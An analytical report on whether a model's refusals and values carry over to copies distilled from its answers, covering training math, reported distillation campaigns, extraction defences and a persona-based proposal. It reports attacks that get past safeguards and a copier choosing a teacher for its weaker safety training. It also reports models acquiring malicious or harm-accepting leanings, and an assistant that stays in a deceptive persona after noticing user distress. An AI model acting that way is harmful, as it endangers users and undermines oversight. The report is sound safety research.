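# Can a model's refusals and values be passed on to copies trained on its answers?

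## How one model is trained on another's answers

Distillation means training one AI model to imitate the outputs of another. A developer puts questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and trains a second model, usually a smaller or weaker one, on the answers. The second model is the copy, which research papers mostly call the student. Distillation costs far less than building the same abilities from scratch, and developers routinely do it to their own models. Some also do it to other companies' models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports three such campaigns against the company's Claude models.

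The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body of large AI developers, warns that copiers can reproduce a model's core capabilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures". The measures relevant here are habits the teacher learned in training, such as refusing to help with a weapon. A company's separate filters, which screen what users send and receive, stay on its own servers. Whether the copy can pick up the teacher's habits from its answers depends on how the training changes the copy's behavior, above all on questions the copier didn't ask.

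### From questions to a copy

Companies rarely publish their training methods, but *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), an open project, documented every step of its own. The team ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to find the best way to teach a small model to reason by training it on a larger model's answers.

The researchers first chose the questions, without considering safety. They tried 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science. Some questions came from human forums, and a language model generated others. Using one or two good sources worked better than mixing sixteen. They then kept only the programming problems that another model rated hardest and the mathematics and science problems that drew the longest answers.

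For the final set, the team then used QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, as the teacher and collected sixteen answers to each question, each with its reasoning written out. Although QwQ-32B scored lower than DeepSeek-R1 on several tests, it produced better copies.

A copier can then filter the answers. Guha and colleagues tested several filters, such as having another model check each answer or keeping only answers that agreed with the majority. None did better than keeping every answer, so they dropped the step. Filtering still matters because it lets a copier choose which of the teacher's answers to leave out of the copy's training.

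The last step is supervised fine-tuning, which continues the training of a model that can already write. Language models handle text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and at each point they assign a probability to every token that could come next. Fine-tuning goes through the teacher's answer token by token and adjusts the copy's weights to make the token the teacher wrote more probable. Guha and colleagues did this with 1.2 million examples (850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science). They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that already worked as an assistant and refused many harmful requests. In this report, "base model" means whatever model the copying starts from, though many researchers use the term only for models with no assistant training. The finished copy, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 53% on a 2025 mathematics competition, compared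 with 63% for a teacher more than four times its size.

### Text, probabilities and scores

OpenThinker3 learned from text alone. Kim and Rush (2016) introduced this method for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. They trained a teacher model, had it translate the training set, and trained the student on those translations as if they were the correct ones. This method matters most for unauthorised copying because, as *SODA* (2026) points out, companies with closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude show outsiders only the generated text.

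Someone who runs the teacher on their own machines can train the copy on the teacher's full token probabilities rather than only on its text. Suppose the teacher's answer continues with the word "sodium". The text shows only that word, but the probabilities might be 70% for "sodium", 25% for "potassium" and 5% for everything else, and the copy can learn to match all of them. This is the older idea, which Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace to work by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in 2015. It normally requires the teacher and copy to divide text into the same tokens. Both methods have the same target because, as Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains, answers sampled from the teacher give an unbiased estimate of its probabilities. But each sampled answer carries less information than the full probabilities.

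In both of these forms, the copy is trained on answers the teacher wrote. In use, it may then go wrong after one early mistake, because the mistake leads to a point that no teacher answer reached. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the copy write the answers. The teacher scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to produce it, and training pushes the copy towards tokens with good scores. Thinking Machines compares learning from the teacher's text to watching a grandmaster play, and on-policy distillation to playing with a coach who grades every move. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses on-policy distillation in-house. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then merging them by using this method to train one model with all of them as teachers.

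*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to train a copy on its own answers using only the teacher's text. A second model learns to tell the copy's answers from the teacher's, and scores the copy higher the harder they are to distinguish.

### What the loss leaves open

Write $Q$ for the copier's questions, $p_T(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the teacher gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the copy, with weights $\theta$. Text-only training searches for weights that make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

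$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_T(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[-\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\Big]$$

To compute the loss, the copier draws a question from $Q$ and an answer from the teacher. For each token $y_t$ in the answer, the loss adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy gave that token, given the question and the answer so far. A token adds nothing if the copy gave it probability 1, and about 4.6 if the copy gave it probability 0.01. The loss is lowest when the copy's probabilities equal the teacher's on every question in $Q$. If the copier filters the answers, $p_T$ describes only the answers that remain.

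Let $H$ be the harmful requests that someone might later put to the copy, and suppose that none of them is in $Q$. The loss then does not depend on how the copy answers requests in $H$. If two copies give identical answers throughout $Q$, but one refuses everything in $H$ and the other complies with all of it, their losses are equal. Which one training produces therefore depends on the base model from which training starts and on generalisation, meaning how changes made to fit the answers to $Q$ affect answers to other inputs.

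The richer forms of distillation do not close this gap. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) gives one general loss that covers them. A researcher can vary which model writes the answers and how to measure the distance between teacher and copy, but the loss is still averaged over a fixed set of questions. If those questions are all about chemistry, the copy is trained only on chemistry questions, even when it writes its own answers.

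There is some theory of how the spreading works. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how training on one example shifts a model's predictions on another. For one small training step on question $x$ with answer $y$, the effect on a different question $x'$ is roughly

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x')\;\approx\;-\eta\;\mathcal{A}(x')\;\mathcal{K}(x',x)\;\mathcal{G}(x,y)$$

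Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathcal{G}$ is the gap between what the copy predicted at $x$ and what the training answer contains. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similarly the network's predictions for the two questions depend on its weights, and $\mathcal{A}$ keeps the probabilities summing to one. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) compares this to mechanics, where the gap is a force and the similarity affects how that force acts on the other example.

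Let $x$ be an ordinary chemistry problem and $x'$ a request for a poison. If $\mathcal{K}$ is close to zero, training on $x$ leaves the copy's response to $x'$ much as it was in the base model. If $\mathcal{K}$ is large, the training also shifts the response to $x'$, in a direction that depends on the chemistry answers. A million answers that go straight to the solution may make the copy more likely to do the same for the poison request, while answers that stop to weigh a hazard might have the opposite effect. Similarity between $Q$ and $H$ can therefore help or harm safety, depending on what the answers contain. Because $\mathcal{K}$ depends on the network's current weights, the same data can also affect two base models differently. The formula describes a single small step and, as *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) notes, applies directly only to the first token of an answer. It cannot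 predict the combined effect of a million steps, so the dispute has to be tested by experiment.

The results of those experiments can depend on details that look trivial. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled a small Gemma model twice on the same harmless instructions, using the teacher's full probabilities. The runs differed only in format. One used plain text, and the other used a chat format, with the markers that normally separate the user's turns from the model's. Before distillation, the model complied with 16% of the harmful requests in a test called SORRY-Bench. Afterwards it complied with 19% in the plain run and 51% in the chat run. The test also used the chat format, and this similarity between training and test may explain part of the increase. It cannot explain all of it,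 because the model complied with 18% when only the student's side used the chat format.

### A capability, a refusal and a disposition

So far this report has used "safeguard" for several things that may not generalise in the same way. For example, a teacher model might solve chemistry problems, refuse to help make a poison, and volunteer a warning about fumes when someone asks how to clean laboratory glassware.

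Solving the problems is a capability, but warning of the fumes comes from a disposition, a general leaning in the model's decisions, in this case towards avoiding harm even if that makes the answer longer. Researchers who measure such dispositions call them propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) add that the two must be measured differently, because more capability never makes success on a task less likely, whereas a propensity can be too weak or too strong for the task. For example, a copy that warned of fumes whenever someone mentioned table salt would have too much of the teacher's caution and be a worse chemistry assistant.

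Declining to help with the poison is a refusal. A refusal is narrower than a disposition because it occurs only when the model judges a request harmful, and even then not always. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) examined the inner workings of several models and found that they encode harmfulness and refusal separately. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the directions that encode the two are nearly unrelated (their cosine is 0.16, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). A copy might therefore still recognise a dangerous request but no longer refuse it. A test that counts refusals would also reveal little about the fumes.

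The difference matters because it affects which answers show each trait. If $Q$ consists of ordinary chemistry questions, nearly every answer shows the capability, some show the disposition, and none show the refusal. The disposition is therefore the only one of the teacher's protective traits that harmless answers could demonstrate to the copy. This leaves aside subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through data that has no visible connection to it.

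A model trained on another's answers to learn a skill can also pick up traits that its developers didn't seek. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), on models that operate websites, observes that a teacher's text mixes its decisions with its phrasing and tone, so a student trained on the text learns both. Piskorz and colleagues found that students took on less of this incidental style when they trained on their own answers, with a loss that penalised tokens to which the teacher assigned low probability. Style is a much shallower trait than an aversion to harm, so its transfer is weak evidence about whether deeper traits transfer.

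### Failing to acquire safeguards, and losing them

When people say that copies lack the original's safeguards, they may mean that the copy failed to acquire the teacher's safeguards, or that it lost safeguards its own base model already had.

OpenThinker3 lost some of its base model's safeguards against harmful requests. Guha and colleagues gave both models 400 harmful requests from a test called HarmBench and counted the responses that a judging model gave the worst possible score. These made up 14.5% of the base model's responses and 55.5% of the copy's. The copy also refused slightly more of 250 harmless prompts worded to look dangerous (5.6%, against 4.4% for the base model), so it had not simply stopped refusing. Budathoki and colleagues saw the same kind of loss in a small Llama model, whose compliance on HarmBench rose from 12% to 40% after distillation in the chat format.

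If the base model had started at 90%, the 55.5% would instead mean that the copy had gained protection, though perhaps less than its teacher had. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the copy's rate alone. Even a comparison with the base model can mislead, since a copy may lose most of its old refusals while picking up a little of the teacher's caution. To isolate the teacher's contribution, researchers need to train a second copy from the same base model on the same questions, but with answers from a teacher that lacks the trait.

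Whether safeguards carry over to the copy also depends a lot on what the copier wants. Guha and colleagues can be called indifferent copiers here, because they sought reasoning ability and included no safety data, though they later recommended that future versions add some. An indifferent copier has no reason to remove a safeguard that carries over, unless it interferes with the capability the copier wants. A hostile copier wants the safeguards gone and will work to remove them.

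A hostile copier can also choose which questions to ask and which answers to train on. *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, considers a well-meaning developer who relies mainly on the same two tools. The developer distils a strong but untrustworthy model into a weaker one to leave its bad tendencies behind. The essay warns that this might fail because the exact pattern of a teacher's answers may carry so much information about the teacher that the copy ends up with a similar internal structure and roughly the same safety properties, even if no single answer shows anything wrong. Redwood Research raises this as a worry about bad traits, but if it is right, good traits might be just as hard to leave behind.

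Suppose an indifferent copier fine-tunes a base model on the text of a teacher model's answers to harmless questions $Q$. The question is whether a developer can train the teacher so that the resulting copy avoids harm on requests $H$ outside $Q$ more often than a copy trained on answers to the same questions from an equally capable teacher that did not have that training.

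## The view that refusals stay behind because copiers never ask harmful questions

Companies that complain of unauthorised copying hold that copies gain their models' abilities but not their safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that illicit copies "are unlikely to retain" the safeguards that keep people from using Claude to develop bioweapons or run cyberattacks. By September, the company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) stated without qualification that the safeguards "do not transfer" when an unauthorised lab distils its models, though it cited no test of safeguards beside that sentence. The Frontier Model Forum expects copies with strong coding abilities to have learned "little, if any, of the safety training of their source models". OpenAI warned in a memo, quoted in The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*, that covert distillation can produce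 models without key guardrails and so lead to "dangerous outputs in high-risk domains".

The reasoning behind these statements has four premises:

1. Copiers ask for reasoning, programming and tool use, because those are the abilities they want.
2. A model refuses only when it meets a harmful request, so its answers to harmless questions contain no refusals.
3. Training on a set of answers does not fix how the copy behaves on requests outside that set.
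4. If a few refusals get into the data anyway, the copier throws them out, since a refusal teaches nothing about mathematics or code.

If all four premises hold, the copy's training data contains no refusals from its teacher, and nothing in the training rewards refusing. The argument applies even if the copier isn't hostile. A company that cares only about programming would collect only programming answers, so its copy would end up without the teacher's refusals.

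The conclusion is only that a copy doesn't inherit refusals from the model whose answers it was trained on. The copy might still refuse many harmful requests because its base model did. Anthropic's description of dangerous capabilities spreading "with many protections stripped out entirely" is therefore a stronger claim than these premises support.

### What copiers ask for

Most of what outsiders know about copiers' questions comes from the companies and governments that accuse them. In February, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers. MiniMax's exchanges, over 13 million, targeted tool use and agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs programs over many steps. Moonshot's 3.4 million or more covered reasoning, coding, data analysis and operating computers. DeepSeek's exchanges, just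 over 150,000, were more varied and included reasoning tasks, grading other answers against a rubric, and requests for censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions.

So about four-fifths of the exchanges came from a campaign to learn programming and tool use. In Anthropic's paraphrase, a typical prompt instructed Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Claude has no reason to refuse such a prompt, and Anthropic notes that it may look benign until thousands of variations arrive.

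The September report adds campaigns by seven Chinese labs and gives totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | reasoning on software engineering and long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | reasoning, partly on its own customers' requests |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | reasoning, partly on requests from customers using coding tools |
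| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | reasoning, mostly cleaned up for use in training |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | new answers to its customers' past conversations and coding sessions |

The periods differ too much to rank the companies, but Alibaba's campaign was about nine times as large as the three February campaigns combined.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI make similar accusations in a joint advisory (2026) on copying by Chinese companies. They say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies' main concern is the loss of US technological leadership. They list software engineering, mathematics and work as an agent among the abilities the companies wanted to copy, which fits the first premise. But they also list legal work, coaching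 and creative writing for DeepSeek, and customer service for Alibaba. A teacher model has more opportunities to show its values when coaching someone than when writing a sorting algorithm.

The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic's February post also argues for US export controls on advanced chips. The dates in the advisory's account of DeepSeek are also inconsistent. It says DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 "between late 2024 and mid-2025". OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but that still wouldn't fit the period they give.

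DeepSeek's researchers have disputed the charge over R1. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 allegations as "later rebutted", citing a DeepSeek paper among its sources, and adds that they have since resurfaced. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* questions whether the number of exchanges is a good measure of the benefit. Researchers have often seen a teacher's answers make a student worse, so a lab has to work out how to use them.

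The argument about refusals depends more on the kind of questions copiers ask than on the number, and the September report describes a large exception to the first premise. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi sent their own customers' conversations to Claude, and SenseTime bought records of other people's exchanges with it. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 customer requests in one ten-day period. A copier that gathers data this way lets its customers choose the questions, and some customers ask for things that a careful model might decline. One Moonshot user, whom Anthropic thinks likely had ties to China's military, wanted Claude to analyze footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras and judge whether one tracked person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic doesn't say how Claude responded.

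### Where refusals turn up

The second premise is close to true for a set of mathematics problems, but less true for broad public question sets, which include a wide range of the questions people ask chatbots. In a Google DeepMind sample of 10,000 such prompts, one of two models refused 210. At that rate, a million answers would contain about 21,000 refusals.

Models also refuse harmless requests by mistake, as OpenThinker3's base model sometimes did. These refusals could enter a copier's data even if the copier never asks a harmful question, but a copy trained on them might learn the teacher's mistakes along with its caution.

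A model can also express concern about harm without refusing. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese app studio that had Claude play more than 4,700 characters on dating apps, which the studio advertised as fully human. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some where users had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude's reasoning mentioned the harm, but its replies stayed in character. Copiers especially want reasoning, so a passage like this could end up in a copy's training data, where it would show the copy a model that notices harm and carries on.

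The premise should therefore be that refusals are rare in the data copiers collect. The argument can still work with that premise, but it then depends more on the claim that copiers discard the few refusals they get.

### What the answers leave unsettled

The third premise is the strongest of the four because it follows from the loss, which does not depend on how the copy responds to the harmful requests in $H$. Adding harmless data doesn't change this, so a developer can't guarantee a copy's refusals by training the teacher.

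But if copiers never ask harmful questions, it follows only that their training data do not determine how the copy responds to harmful requests. The data may still change those responses a great deal, as they did for the worse in OpenThinker3. If harmless answers can do that much damage, it would be odd to assume that no choice of harmless answers could do any good.

Anthropic's case against distillation also depends on generalisation. The company says its research found that distilling a frontier model can help a copy develop dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity, even when the collected exchanges contain little about either. On this account, the copy gains abilities in subjects outside $Q$ without gaining the original model's safeguards.

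Someone who holds this view can defend the claim that abilities carry over to a copy while refusals don't. Practice on hard chemistry problems helps a copy answer a request for a poison, because both call on much of the same reasoning, but it gives no practice at refusing. This is a good argument about refusals, although only tests on the copies can show how far it holds. It is weaker about a disposition such as warning about fumes, because ordinary answers do give practice at that.

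*Imprinting* (2026) built teachers with a leaning towards accepting harm and found that students could acquire this leaning from data with no harmful requests or refusals in it. This rules out the strongest reading of the third premise, that only demonstrated behaviour carries over. It leaves open whether an aversion to harm spreads as readily as an acceptance of it. Harmless data might easily weaken safeguards but rarely strengthen them, and nothing in the loss function is inconsistent with that.

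### What a copier throws away

The evidence for the fourth premise is mostly indirect. As Javaheri and colleagues point out, outsiders don't know how the accused companies train their models. But Anthropic reports that some of them sort their data. Zhipu used Claude to score and filter training examples, and in ten days it ran 770,609 exchanges through a process for cleaning up reasoning. Xiaomi had Claude judge the quality of certain answers. The joint advisory describes quality checks for signs that a teacher's developer has tampered with answers.

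Refusals don't appear in any of these accounts, but a refusal to write a program is a failed answer by almost any standard of quality, so a filter would probably remove it even if its builder never considered safety. A copier who followed Guha and colleagues would skip the filter and keep the refusals. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for large companies with complex pipelines and doubtful for anyone copying on a small budget.

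A copier can also abandon a teacher model entirely. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to improve the cybersecurity skills of its GLM-5.3 model by learning from Claude Fable, but gave up because Fable's cybersecurity safeguards degraded the results. Its staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

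This episode counts against the first premise, because Zhipu wanted a dangerous ability and asked about it directly. It broadly supports the fourth. It also suggests a limit on passing on values through answers. If a protective trait spoils the data a copier wants, the copier has a reason to choose another teacher. A trait that doesn't make the data less useful, such as a short and accurate safety warning, gives the copier less reason to switch.

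### GLM-5.3 as evidence

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in 2026, and Anthropic has since used it as an example of what distillation leads to. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested how easily an attacker could get past the model's safeguards. Simple techniques worked 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models.

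This is good evidence that GLM-5.3 is easy to misuse, but weak evidence about inheritance, because copied answers were only one part of what went into the model. Zhipu also chose the base model, the rest of the training and how much to spend on safety. Filters on Anthropic's servers may also have helped the Claude models in the comparison, and no copy could inherit those filters. To find out what the copying did, researchers would need to compare GLM-5.3 with an otherwise identical model trained without the copied answers. Without that comparison, the published figures can't show whether copying weakened the model's refusals or slightly strengthened them.

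Anthropic's later *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) is more careful on this point. It says that distilled models "have, in practice, been released without proportionally robust safeguards". That describes what companies release, and it would be true whether the copies had inherited nothing or had inherited some caution and their makers had added too little to it.

### Blocking the copying

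If a model's answers can't pass on its safeguards, the obvious way to prevent unsafe copies is to prevent copying. The joint advisory recommends that US companies detect suspicious accounts and prompts, share intelligence with one another, and subtly alter their responses to suspected copiers so that copiers gain less from them. These measures are meant to make copying fail and don't address how a copy would behave if the copying succeeded.

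Other supporters of the policy would keep it even if every copy behaved well. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from a Washington think tank, treats copying as part of China's effort to make up for the advanced chips that export controls deny it. Evidence that safeguards carry over would therefore remove only one of the reasons for blocking. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they commit to new restrictions.

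The companies concentrate on protecting their models' reasoning, which they hide from users or show only in summary. In October 2026, Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its new methods had cut the number of reasoning tokens copiers extract by around 90 to 99%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar problem, an effort under way since the first week of July 2026 to extract reasoning that the company protects. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published that November, describes its defences. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports the main result: in an internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against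 the later GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, an attacker would need about 500 attempts for each success, up from about two.

These are large improvements, but OpenAI's figure covers only the attacks its own testers tried, and Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. A small share of a very large campaign is also still a lot of data. If a defence had stopped 99% of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, about 1.5 million would have remained, more than the 1.2 million examples used to train OpenThinker3. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's percentage refers to reasoning tokens rather than exchanges, and a frontier developer wants far more than a small model's abilities. But it suggests that some copying will continue and that the copies' behaviour will still matter.

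### Answers that are hard to learn from

Other defences try to make the answers that copiers obtain less useful for training. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine such defences. The teacher model, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general conversation. Jiang applied each defence to the same answers, trained a smaller Qwen model on the result, and compared that model with one trained on the unaltered answers.

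Most of the defences had little effect. With the heaviest paraphrasing, the copy scored 69.4% on a mathematics test, slightly above the 67.8% it scored with no defence. Replacing 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones lowered the copy's score for open-ended conversation from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 but hardly affected mathematics or programming. Jiang's only defence with a large effect was to remove the reasoning and leave the bare answer, which lowered the mathematics score to 31.4%. The programming score did not change, probably because a finished program already contains most of the reasoning behind it.

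These copiers were also easy opponents. They trained on whatever they received. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, model the contest as a game in which both sides adapt. The developer wants answers that stay close to the teacher's normal ones but teach a copier as little as possible. The best defence in their model is

$$\pi_{\text{rel}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}$$

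Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the undefended teacher gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi_{\text{rel}}$ is the probability after the defence. The value $v$ measures how much the answer would help a copier with the task they care about, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. When $\lambda v$ is 2, the defence cuts an answer's weight to about 14% of its original value, before rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. The developer can't know $v$ exactly, so they have to estimate it with a stand-in for the copier's model.

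Allouah and colleagues then tested leading defences against copiers who adapt to them. On two sets of mathematics problems, these copiers reached accuracies roughly 50% higher, in relative terms, than copiers who treated all the training data alike. The researchers consider this a lower bound on what leaks, since a real copier could do more. They propose a defence that takes fewer resources, and conclude that strong distillation remains difficult to stop.

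Javaheri and colleagues are more pessimistic still. They found that some defences that look effective right after the copying stop working once the copier trains the model further. They also found that copies could gain about as much reasoning ability from what closed models currently show their users as from the full hidden reasoning. By contrast, O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's research, copies trained on the exact reasoning did better than copies trained on high-level summaries, even after some further training. The results might differ because OpenAI studied coding and defensive security while Javaheri and colleagues studied mainly mathematics, or because OpenAI's further training was light. If the amount of training explains the disagreement, hiding the reasoning will protect least against the copiers with the most computing power.

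All of these defences also affect customers. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks a model for a proof. Leaving out steps would frustrate both a copier and the researcher.

The defences also differ in how they would affect any values that a teacher's answers express. The formula above leaves the balance between two answers unchanged if they are equally useful to the copier, so a teacher could still warn about fumes as often as before. Removing the reasoning is less selective, because a copy trained only on answers like "42" learns less mathematics and also has no explanation of why the teacher avoids harm.

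## The view that a model's values can be put into its ordinary answers

Instead of hiding a model's reasons, a developer could train the model to show in everyday answers how and why it avoids harm. A copy would then learn from those answers whether or not the copier wanted it to. The case for this has four premises:

1. A copy trained on many answers comes to behave like the kind of assistant that would write them.
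2. A teacher's values leave marks on its answers to harmless questions.
3. A developer can strengthen those marks by training the teacher.
4. The character that a copy picks up from harmless answers also shapes its responses to requests unlike any in its training data.

No one appears to have published the whole argument. Researchers at Anthropic have argued for something close to the first and fourth premises as part of a general account of how assistants learn, and experiments on traits that pass between models are relevant to the second. The third premise, and the idea of using all four to make unauthorised copies safer, are reconstructed from research done for other purposes.

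The argument accepts that the loss leaves a copy's responses to harmful requests open. It predicts what training will put in that gap.

### Answers as evidence about a character

The general account comes from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). Before a language model becomes an assistant, its developer trains it to predict text from books, websites and conversations. To predict what a person in a text will write next, the model must represent some of that person's knowledge, aims and temperament. Marks and colleagues call such a represented character a persona, and they hold that an AI assistant is one of these personas, which later training picks out and refines.

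*The Persona Selection Model* sets this out in four steps. First, the initial training stage gives the model a probability distribution over personas, which includes many guesses about what the assistant is like (helpful, say, or manipulative). Second, each later training example, a question $x$ with an answer $y$, is evidence about which guesses are right. Third, guesses that made $y$ likely gain weight and guesses that made it unlikely lose weight, which produces a new distribution over personas. Fourth, the assistant's character largely determines how the system behaves, so we can predict its behaviour by asking what that character would do.

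The updating resembles Bayes' rule. Let $c$ be the guess that the assistant is careful about harm, $r$ the guess that it is reckless, and $D$ a set of $n$ training answers. Then

$$\frac{P(c\mid D)}{P(r\mid D)}=\frac{P(c)}{P(r)}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(y_i\mid x_i,c)}{P(y_i\mid x_i,r)}$$

If a careful assistant were 1% more likely than a reckless one to write each answer, 1,000 answers would multiply the odds that the careful one wrote them by about 21,000. An answer that both were equally likely to write, such as "42", would leave the odds unchanged. In real training, answers from one teacher are not independent pieces of evidence, and Marks and colleagues think it goes somewhat too far to treat fine-tuning as nothing but this kind of updating. Still, the formula shows how a model trained on a million answers could pick up a trait too faint to notice in any one of them.

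Much of the evidence for the persona account comes from surprising failures. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues discuss, Jan Betley and others trained a model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code, and in unrelated conversations the model then expressed a desire to harm people. The training did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. On the persona account, this is because someone who inserts flaws unasked is probably malicious, while someone who does it on request is only following instructions.

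By the same reasoning, good character may be harder to pass on than bad. Few decent assistants would sabotage a program, so one sabotaged program is strong evidence of malice. But a working program is little evidence of good character, because nearly every competent assistant writes them, including those that would help make a poison. A teacher's good answers reveal its values only where an indifferent but competent assistant would have answered differently.

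The essay *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* tests the first premise on ordinary answers. The researchers collected Claude Sonnet 4's answers to 1,000 everyday questions and removed any that named a model or an AI company. They trained OLMo-3-32B, an open model with no assistant training, on the rest. The trained model called itself Claude in 52.8% of samples, compared with 2.8% after training on human-written answers. The researchers think that OLMo's earlier training data included Claude's writing from the web, and that the model had already learned which name goes with that style.

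The style of the answers seems to have mattered more than their content. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers in clipped "caveman" English, nearly all of the effect disappeared in two of the three assistant models they tested. Claude's opinions did not transfer along with its name. A Qwen model that called itself Claude in 40% of samples still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China all five times they asked, whereas Claude itself hedged. The researchers ran each setup only once, and Qwen's developers may have trained it heavily on such questions. But the result suggests that a developer can't count on a copy recognising its teacher and adopting the values that go with the name, and would need to have those values in the answers themselves.

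### What a harmless question can reveal

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what its confidential instructions are. The chatbot could reply that it doesn't know or that it can't say. Both replies keep the secret, but the first is a lie, and Marks and colleagues predict that training on it would make the assistant more willing to lie in general. The request isn't dangerous and neither reply mentions honesty, but the teacher's choice between them still reveals something about its values.

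Many marks are much fainter than this. *Imprinting* compared a harm-accepting teacher with a harm-avoiding one on science questions that both had answered correctly. At about 98% of positions in the answers, the two would have chosen the same next token. Their differences were often over ordinary words such as "how" and "hold". Copies trained on the answers still took on some of each teacher's leaning, but a developer can't easily design or check marks that no reader can see, so the proposal relies on visible ones.

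### Three carriers and an example

A carrier, in this proposal, is a feature of an answer through which a value could reach a copy. There are three:

- An explanation gives the reason why the model does something or leaves it undone.
- Consistent weighing of harm shows in the choices the model makes within ordinary tasks. It takes more care when more is at stake, and does so across many kinds of task.
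- A self-description is a statement by the model about its own values.

Suppose someone at an online shop asks for a command that deletes the records of customers who haven't ordered for seven years. A plain answer would be:

```sql
DELETE FROM customers
WHERE last_order < now() - interval '7 years';
```

The command does what the user asked, but it also deletes the records of anyone the shop still owes a refund, and the shop can't recover those records without a backup. The table compares this answer with three others, each using one carrier.

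| Answer | What it contains | What a copy could learn | How easily a copier could strip it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | The command alone | How to delete records by date | There is nothing to strip |
| With an explanation | The command, plus "Check for open refunds first, because those customers could lose their only proof of what you owe them" | Deleting data can hurt people outside the conversation | Easily if it stands apart from the code, less easily if it is part of reasoning the copier wants |
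| With harm weighed | A script that skips customers with open refunds and archives the other records before deleting them | Either to protect the people a task affects, or just to write cautious deletion scripts | With difficulty, since removing the checks means rewriting the script and making it worse |
| With a self-description | The command, plus "I try not to harm people who have no say in a request" | An assistant like this one avoids harm, whatever the subject | Most easily, since the sentence is about the model and the task doesn't need it |

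The cautious script is the hardest to strip, but it is also the most ambiguous. An engineer who didn't care about the customers might write it to protect the shop from complaints. In the formula above, the script would therefore favour the careful assistant only slightly over a competent but indifferent one. The explanation is much less ambiguous because it gives the customers' loss as the reason, which also applies to requests unrelated to databases.

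Self-descriptions apply most widely, and there is some evidence that training a model on statements can change what it does. In a study that Marks and colleagues cite, Lukas Berglund and others trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training had included no examples of it doing so.

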